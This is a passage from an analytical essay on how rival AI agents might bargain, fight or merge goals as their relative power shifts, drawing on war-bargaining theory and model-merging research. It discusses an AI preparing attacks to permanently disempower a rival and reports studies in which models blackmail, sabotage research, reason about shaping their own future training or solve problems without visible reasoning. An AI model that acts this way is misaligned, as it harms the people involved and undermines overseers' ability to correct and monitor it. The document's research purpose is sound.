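| 3 months | 1.46 | 1.78 |
| 6 months | 2.13 | 3.17 |

If everyone's progress speeds up and the follower stays three months behind, the leader's advantage grows. The advantage stays the same only if the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time.

The slower rate in the table comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which used METR's data to estimate that closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months and open models' every 3.9 months. Open models lagged by 4.4 months, so the closed models' horizon was 1.74 times as long. If both trends had continued, the open models would have caught up in about eleven months. Epoch AI, however, found that the lag had grown slightly, so even with public data it can be hard to tell which side is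 gaining.

Two agents with the same long-run growth can also take turns in the lead. Suppose their developers each release a model every six months, three months apart, and each new model matches the best available at the time. The newer model then has 1.78 times the older one's horizon. If the odds of winning a fight equal that ratio, the agent with the newer model has a 64% chance of winning, and the advantage switches every three months. Agents may tolerate such swings more easily than a lasting shift, because each has a reason to be generous while it is ahead, like the households that insured each other against bad years. But knowing that its lead will soon end also gives each agent a reason to fight while it is ahead.

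Time horizons don't measure bargaining power, though. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and models do worse on messier work. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

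The estimates also depend on how long people took to do the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in them could make individual horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect both agents' horizons, so the ratio between the horizons is probably more reliable than either one.

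Even an exact ratio of two agents' horizons wouldn't give the odds of either winning a fight. An agent with 1.78 times its rival's horizon would win 57% of the time if the odds equal the square root of the ratio, and 85% of the time if they equal its cube. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth for AI agents, and the two would justify compromises on very different terms.

### When a lead becomes power over a rival

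The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study what they call the polarity problem, which is whether one superintelligent AI will end up in control or several will coexist. In their model, two AIs go through the same period of development, one starting later than the other. The leader then needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, and the follower needs time to prepare a defence. The leader wins if

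attack time < lag + defence time.

The length of the development period does not affect the leader's chance of winning, because both AIs go through it. The leader is almost certain to win if the follower is 60 days behind, an attack takes about 6 days to prepare, and a defence takes about 3. Its chance is around 0.3% if the follower is only 15 days behind and an attack takes about 30 days.

If a follower were 93 days behind, a lag like the one Raschka measured, and a defence took 20 days, the leader would win with any attack it could prepare in less than 113 days. If the follower were two weeks behind, the leader would have only 34 days.

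In this model, growth that both agents share can still shift power. Suppose the lag is 90 days, an attack takes 150 days and a defence takes 20. The follower is ready after 110 days, so it is safe. Both agents then learn to work twice as fast, so an attack takes 75 days and a defence takes 10. If the follower is still 90 days behind, it isn't ready until day 100, and the leader wins. If its lag has also halved, to 45 days, it is ready on day 55 and remains safe.

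Growth in both agents' resources can also make attacks easier or harder. Suppose A's software has 100 flaws, and A and B each have the resources to find one. They will probably find different flaws, so B can get in through one that A hasn't repaired. If both can find all 100, A can repair them before B attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that cybersecurity favours the attacker when both sides invest little and may favour the defender when they invest more.

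The model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and never considers a deal. For agents that do bargain, the inequality is better read as describing their outside options. A leader that could win an attack can demand nearly everything, but its threat becomes much weaker once its rival's defence is ready. This change is so abrupt that the agents would struggle to compensate each other for it step by step.

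### Giving up growth to keep the peace

The discussion so far has taken B's growth as given. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising side doesn't bargain over the growth itself. Because B can't credibly promise to be generous once it is strong, it can instead give up some of its future strength now, so that it will have to be generous later.

In Chadefaux's model, two states divide both a territory and the military capabilities that determine their odds of winning a war in the next period. He proves that they never fight, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. Powell's condition for breakdown therefore matters only where the parties can't bargain over power, or where the losses from doing so are too large.

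In the two-period example, A's chance of winning was going to fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and A expected 1.5 from fighting at once. Suppose B accepts a smaller upgrade that leaves A with a 0.65 chance. B will then have to give A 0.55 of the second resource. If B also gives A 0.95 of the first, A gets 1.5 in total and has no reason to fight, while B gets 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it would expect from a fight. A deal is possible with any upgrade that keeps A's chance at 0.6 or higher. The speed limit on AI progress in AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario works in a similar way.

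States have made deals to limit shifts in their relative power. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken Britain's. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of five powers and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, went further by putting two industries essential for war, coal and steel, under a joint authority while letting Germany's economy grow. The authority could monitor members and fine them but couldn't physically force them to comply.

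Chadefaux thinks such restraint is more common than it looks, because states often hold back without negotiating when they expect a rival to react. This is plausible but hard to test, since there is usually little evidence of why a state never built a larger army. He also acknowledges that arms control in the 1930s failed to stop Germany's rise.

### Where such a deal fails

Some capabilities, such as the experience of a state's soldiers, can't be handed over. Chadefaux considers this less serious than it seems, because experience is of little use without material resources. The same may be true of an AI developer's knowledge. If B's developer finds a way to get three times as much out of each chip, B could offset the gain by giving up two thirds of its chips.

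A capability that comes in large units is harder to bargain over. A state either has its first nuclear weapon or doesn't, so it may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that the state itself, rather than the rival, is in danger.

A deal can also fail if the agents bargain over something that is both valuable and a source of power, and one agent is much less patient than the other. Suppose A and B divide a stock of computing power in each of two periods. A would win a fight in the first period with probability 0.6, but B is growing, so A's probability of winning in the second period will be only half the share of computing power it holds in the first. Each agent loses 0.1 if they fight, and B sets the terms in the second period. If A values both periods equally, it expects 1.1 from fighting in the first period and needs 0.8 of that period's computing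 power to match that.

If B also values both periods equally, it agrees, because the deal gives it 0.2 now and 0.7 later, a total of 0.9, compared with 0.7 from a fight. But if B values the second period only a fifth as much as the first, it refuses, because the deal is worth 0.34 to it and a fight is worth 0.38. B might be that impatient if its developer plans to replace it soon. If A were as impatient as B, it would ask for only 0.58, and B would accept.

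The concession can hurt B more than it helps if there is a third party, C, because weakening itself to reassure A also makes B weaker against C. If B gains 0.2 by avoiding a fight with A but loses 0.05 in its dealings with each of its other rivals, four other rivals are enough to cancel the gain. Chadefaux's three-player model rules out alliances, so it doesn't cover a case in which A, B and C all agree to limit their growth.

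Leaders can also change. In 1930 a gunman tried to kill Japan's prime minister, who had signed a further naval agreement that many on the right saw as treason. A new leader may value military strength for its own sake and abandon the planned reductions. An AI agent's successor, or new management at its developer, could do the same.

### When a concession invites the next demand

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, considers a different danger, that a concession weakens the state that makes it. Two states repeatedly divide territory, and whoever holds more of it is stronger in the next round. In each round, one state makes a demand, and the other accepts or fights. Fearon proves that the states never fight if the territory is perfectly divisible, neither side is risk-seeking, and the odds of winning change smoothly with what each side holds.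 Instead, the stronger side takes a little at a time, and each demand is just small enough for the other to accept. The proof also assumes that both sides are equally patient, an assumption Chadefaux drops.

How far this goes depends on how much an agent's extra resources help it in a fight. Suppose B holds 60% of the computing power and makes the demands. Both agents value each round at 90% of the one before, and a fight would reduce A's payoff by the value of a whole round's resource.

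If the odds of winning equal the cube of the ratio between the agents' holdings, B's share rises to 61%, 63%, 65% and 67% over four rounds. A's chance of winning a fight is then so poor that it accepts 6% in the fifth round and nothing afterwards, so the compromise ends without a fight. If the odds equal the square root of the ratio, B's share rises to about 71% and stays there. Even if B had started with 90%, its share would have fallen to 71%, because A would have fought rather than accept less. Fearon calls the first situation offence dominance and the second defence dominance.

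Chadefaux's and Fearon's results are compatible because the effect of a concession depends on which agent makes it. If the rising agent gives computing power to the declining one, the transfer compensates the declining agent now and protects it later. If the declining agent gives computing power to the rising one, each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse.

Smooth change matters in both models. Fearon points out that the more patient the two sides are, the smaller the share transferred each round. If the agents can transfer computing power only in whole data centres, a patient agent may fight rather than give up even one.

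### Chips, data and training runs

Computing power is the easiest of these to bargain over, because the parties can count chips and transfer them in fairly small numbers. But chips help an agent achieve its goals as well as making it stronger, so giving them up sets back both, and Fearon's feedback applies. A limit on chips also has to allow for each side learning to use them more efficiently, which a rival may not be able to see.

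B can share data without losing it. Chadefaux's model treats power as a fixed stock, so one side's gain is the other's loss, but B could share data to bring A up to B's level instead of holding itself back. B couldn't take the data back afterwards, and C might get a copy.

Training is harder to divide, because an upgrade can change an agent's strength all at once. The parties could still agree on timing. In the example with releases three months apart, the advantage would stop alternating if both developers released their models on the same day. They could also replace one large upgrade with several small ones.

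Today's agents can't make most of these offers. The two coding agents can trade effort, test results and the computing time they have booked, but their developers decide how many chips to use, what data to train on and when to release a new version. The company using them could delay B's upgrade until A's is ready. The developers could do more, but each has other rivals to worry about, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

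### Tracking agents that work together

Researchers could learn much more from repeatedly measuring agents deployed together than from occasionally comparing new models. They could have two such agents compete directly every month, and just before and after each upgrade, each with the computing power it has in deployment. They would estimate one agent's chance of winning each contest, then compare the largest change in that chance with the share of the stakes that a real fight would destroy.

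If the lead regularly changes hands, the agents may be able to keep fairly steady terms. If one agent keeps gaining in small steps, they are more likely to renegotiate. If a single upgrade would raise one agent's chance of winning a fight by 30 percentage points and wouldn't soon be reversed, the other agent would have a strong reason to fight before the upgrade, unless fighting would be extremely destructive.

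The researchers could also vary how much computing power each agent gets. If doubling one agent's computing power more than doubles its odds of winning, small leads will tend to grow, and a declining agent should be wary of trading away its computer chips. Measuring how long attacks and defences take in the same contests would show whether a lag of a few weeks or months is enough to be decisive. Repeating the measurements with newer models would show whether the answer changes as all the agents improve.

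## Whether the goals of trained models can be combined and preserved

Agents that can't limit a shift in their relative power might still make it harmless by merging before it happens. A and B would have to combine their goals in one successor in the agreed proportions, and those proportions would have to survive any later training. The theory of mergers represents each goal as a utility function, which is easy to copy or add to another, but today's AI agents are neural networks, and nobody has a formula for their goals.

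### Whether a goal is a separate part of a network

When Dai argued in 2019 that AIs could coordinate by merging, a commenter questioned whether they would have explicit utility functions to merge. Even an AI that acts as if it maximises a utility function might hold that function inside a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down.

Dai replied that nobody would need to write it down. The agents would only have to isolate the part of each network that scores outcomes, then build a successor that maximises a weighted average of their scores. Suppose the two coding agents have weights of 60/40. If A's part gives a plan 0.9 for reliability and B's part gives it 0.2 for features, the plan scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A plan with 0.5 for reliability and 0.7 for features scores 0.58, so the successor picks the first plan. It can do this even if no one understands how either part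 produces its scores.

The scale of the scores does matter. If B's part scored features from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the two plans would get 1.34 and 3.1, and the successor would pick the second. Multiplying all its scores by ten wouldn't change what B does on its own, so A couldn't detect the inflated scores by watching B. Dai accepted that the agents would probably have to look inside each other's networks to settle the weights.

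The part that scores outcomes may also be so entangled with the rest of the network that nobody can isolate it, and this may get worse as networks become more intelligent. Dai answered that there should be other AIs that are nearly as intelligent and have goals that are easy to separate, and that these would outcompete the entangled ones because they could merge and so coordinate better.

The advantage of having separable goals depends on how much a merger adds to other kinds of deal. Agents with inseparable goals can also avoid the cost of a fight by dividing the resource, if the division can be enforced. Separable agents then gain only the extra benefits of merging, which have to make up for any ability they give up. Dai's argument is stronger when relative power is shifting, because a division is then harder to enforce. But developers choose today's designs for other reasons, and customers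 don't ask whether an agent could merge with a rival.

Gatlen Culp thinks a model's values are spread throughout its architecture. Extracting them could take much longer as models grow. If the time increased exponentially with the number of parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts), doubling a model's size could make extraction take a hundred times as long or more. The goal of an agent gaining power would then become harder to extract as the merger became more urgent.

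Even a single goal may be difficult to pass on to a successor. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 takes about a month to build a successor that reliably serves it. Culp gives a 7.4% chance that it could do this well enough in a month, and a 21.3% chance that it would believe it had. These are guesses, but they imply that if Agent-4 believed it had succeeded, there would be at least a 65% chance that it was wrong. Culp expects Agent-4 to put off building its replacement for as long as competition allows.

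### Combining models without extracting their goals

Developers already train models to serve several aims without locating a goal inside the model. They score a model's answers on each aim and train it to raise the weighted total of the scores. A and B could build a successor the same way, each scoring its conduct. Developers also train one copy of a model for each aim and then average the copies' parameters.

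*Rewarded soups*, an early study by Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), compared two ways of combining goals in LLaMA-7b, a small language model. For news, the researchers trained one copy of the model to write complete summaries and another to write factually accurate ones. They averaged the two copies in different proportions and compared the results with models trained on mixtures of both rewards. They measured how far each set of models fell short of an ideal trade-off, so lower scores are better. Mixed training did better on news summaries, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for averaging. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186.

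Averaging works because both copies start from the same trained model and don't move far from it. Rame and colleagues note that it fails for networks trained separately from scratch, and that attempts to fix this by matching up the neurons of two networks have had only moderate success. Agents from rival developers usually have different starting points, and often different numbers of parameters. They would probably have to use mixed rewards, which brings back the problem of exaggerated scores.

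The rewards in this study also had much in common. Apart from summarization, the language tasks used reward models (networks that score answers) that all judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built. A and B are a harder case because they disagree about what the successor should do.

### Equal weights, unequal gains

In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried combining four values: following instructions, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. For each of four small base models, they trained a separate set of added parameters on each value, using about 22,000 pairs of better and worse answers in total. They compared a plain average of the four sets with their own method, which handles conflicts between the values and then trains the merged model further. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each model followed its instructions exactly, and the percentage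 of answer pairs in which it favoured the honest answer.

| Base model | Instructions: before | Plain average | MAPES | Honesty: before | Plain average | MAPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.9 | 34.6 | 35.9 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 | 34.9 | 39.9 | 49.2 | 67.2 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 34.4 | 42.6 | 50.8 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 35.7 | 37.0 | 44.3 | 59.0 | 63.9 |

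Plain averaging made all four models more honest but made three of them worse at following instructions. If each value had belonged to a different party, the party that wanted instructions followed would have had a quarter of the weight, yet in three of the four cases it would have been better off if nobody had trained the model.

Averaging separately trained models beat MODPO, which trains a single model to balance all the values. Across all five benchmarks, the margin was 0.2 to 3.7 points on every base model, and averaging used only three quarters as much training. Mixing the objectives during training therefore doesn't guarantee a better compromise than combining separately trained models.

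Kim and Lee found that training on the four values moved about 71% of the parameters examined in conflicting directions. Suppose that training on the four values changes one parameter by +3, +1, −2 and 0. A plain average raises it by 0.5. Kim and Lee's method first adds up the changes to choose a direction, here upwards, and ignores any change in the other direction, here the −2. It then averages the +3 and the +1, giving more weight to the change that better matches the direction in which its own value improves, so the parameter rises by about 2. Parties to a merger might object to this method, since a goal whose changes are often ignored could lose much more than its agreed weight suggests.

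Kim and Lee's control experiments indicate that most of the recovery after the merge came from the further round of training. Two agents that merged this way would have to agree on that training as well as the merger, because whoever controlled the training could change the balance.

### When the objectives pull apart

*Merge and Guide* (2025) distinguishes combining skills from combining objectives. Skills such as mathematics and translation interfere only weakly, so one merged model can often have both. Objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so no single model satisfies both completely, and someone has to choose a trade-off.

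How much two objectives conflict depends on the task. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measures this by how often two reward models rank a pair of answers in the same order. In dialogue the models systematically disagreed, and improving one objective usually made the other worse. In summarisation their agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance, so a gain on one objective had little to do with the other.

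After the researchers replaced one of the summarisation rewards, a training method called MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries whatever weights they gave the rewards. The summaries differed only slightly more when they trained a separate model for each set of weights. Two parties could therefore bargain at length over weights like these and get nearly the same successor whichever weights they agreed on. They would do better to bargain over what the successor does, such as how it spends a budget.

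### Handing a goal from one model to the next

Goals can also change after training, while an agent is working. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) tested this in a simulated stock market. The operator's standing instructions gave the agent one goal, such as maximising profit, and later messages pressed it to pursue another, such as cutting emissions. Every agent drifted further from its goal over long runs and under pressure, seemingly in part because it increasingly imitated patterns in the record of the run so far.

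Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They measured drift on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that has invested $100, including $20 in stocks that serve the wrong goal, has a drift of 0.2. In ten runs of 30 steps each, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models stayed at essentially zero.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

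In a longer test, the agent had instructions to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten steps of the second before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within the next ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the environmental stocks that GPT-4o-mini had left them.

An agent that takes over carrying out a negotiated compromise could inherit a departure from its terms in the same way. Suppose A and B agreed to split resources 60/40, but the previous agent had gradually moved to 70/30. Its replacement might split new resources 60/40 and leave the existing allocation unchanged, or it might take 70/30 to be the agreed split.

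The same inertia can protect a goal. When Menon and colleagues reversed the instructions partway through a run without changing the model, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A founder might want a successor to resist redirection like this, but it would also make an early mistake harder to correct.

Some of the drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only after the instructions stated that it had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. A second experiment, set in a simulated emergency room, suggests that the tendency to inherit drift also depended heavily on the setting.

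In all of these tests, the goal was in the model's instructions, and each model was supposed to follow one goal at a time. The tests show how a record of past conduct can make an agent deviate from its instructions, but not whether training can give it a lasting mixture of two goals. The models are also more than a year old.

### How far trained values carry over

A merged agent will face situations that its founders didn't train it for. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how well values learned in one setting carry over to others, using fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

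Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

A much smaller set of examples, with 3 million tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or less) instead of about 85 million, worked equally well. In the smaller set, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, whereas in the test the AI faced the dilemma itself. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test mostly improved results on that test.

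The quality of the answers mattered. When Claude made the advice, it rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should behave. Without that step, the model trained on the advice misbehaved in 19% of cases.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the constitutional documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But that training rewarded the model for avoiding harm, which pushed it in the same direction, whereas a compromise would have to survive training by someone who wanted to change it.

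The values also seemed to depend partly on the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 still did. A merged agent would presumably have a new name and role, so its builders couldn't assume that values trained into A or B would carry over.

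Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also saw some kinds of training carry over badly. In their work, one developer taught one set of values, with as many attempts as it needed. Two rivals trying to teach a model a precise balance between conflicting goals would have a harder job.

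They would also find it hard to check the result. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more problems a successor can solve this way, the less its founders can learn from reading its reasoning, and the more they need tools that inspect activity inside the network.

A model may also try to influence its own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but an agent could use the same reasoning to protect its own goal from a compromise it had agreed to.

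Values could also last because developers keep them from one model to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in today's models will strongly influence much more powerful ones, even though the developers call their current guidelines provisional. OpenAI, for example, says that it writes its guidelines with no more than the next three months in mind. If Forethought is right, the first version of a compromise could matter long after the people who wrote it expected to revise it. Nobody has yet measured this effect for a goal shared between rivals.

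### Building a successor to an agreed specification

None of these models bargained over its successor. An experiment could start with two agents trained to pursue different goals, such as making a product reliable or giving it many features. The agents would negotiate how a successor should divide a fixed budget between the two goals, and researchers would build the successor to the agreed terms.

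They could build the successor in several ways and compare the results. One version could learn from a mixture of the two agents' scores. Another could average the agents' parameters, if they share a base model. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) sets out a similar comparison for ordinary objectives. It blends the two trained models closest to the desired balance and compares the blend with the single closest model and with a model trained directly for that balance.

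A further successor could first be given documents that explain the agreement. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about a specification before training them on examples of good behaviour. Models given the same examples could still adopt different values if their specifications differed. Researchers could therefore keep the examples the same, change only the shares in the agreement, and test whether the successor's spending changed to match.

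The researchers would have to measure how the successor spends the budget, not just ask what it values, because a model can recite an agreement without following it. They would test it first on familiar tasks, then on new ones, under a new name, and after it takes over from an agent that had overspent on features. They could then retrain it on unrelated work, and finally on rewards that favour only one of the founders.

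The successor doesn't have to preserve the agreed share exactly. In the first bargaining example, A and B settled on 0.6 for A, but both would have preferred any share between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. If the successor gave A 0.55, A would get less than agreed but still do better than by fighting. If it gave A 0.58 on familiar tasks and 0.45 on new ones, A would have done better to fight. If the share left that range only after someone retrained the successor, A and B could still merge safely, as long as they also agreed on who was allowed to retrain it.
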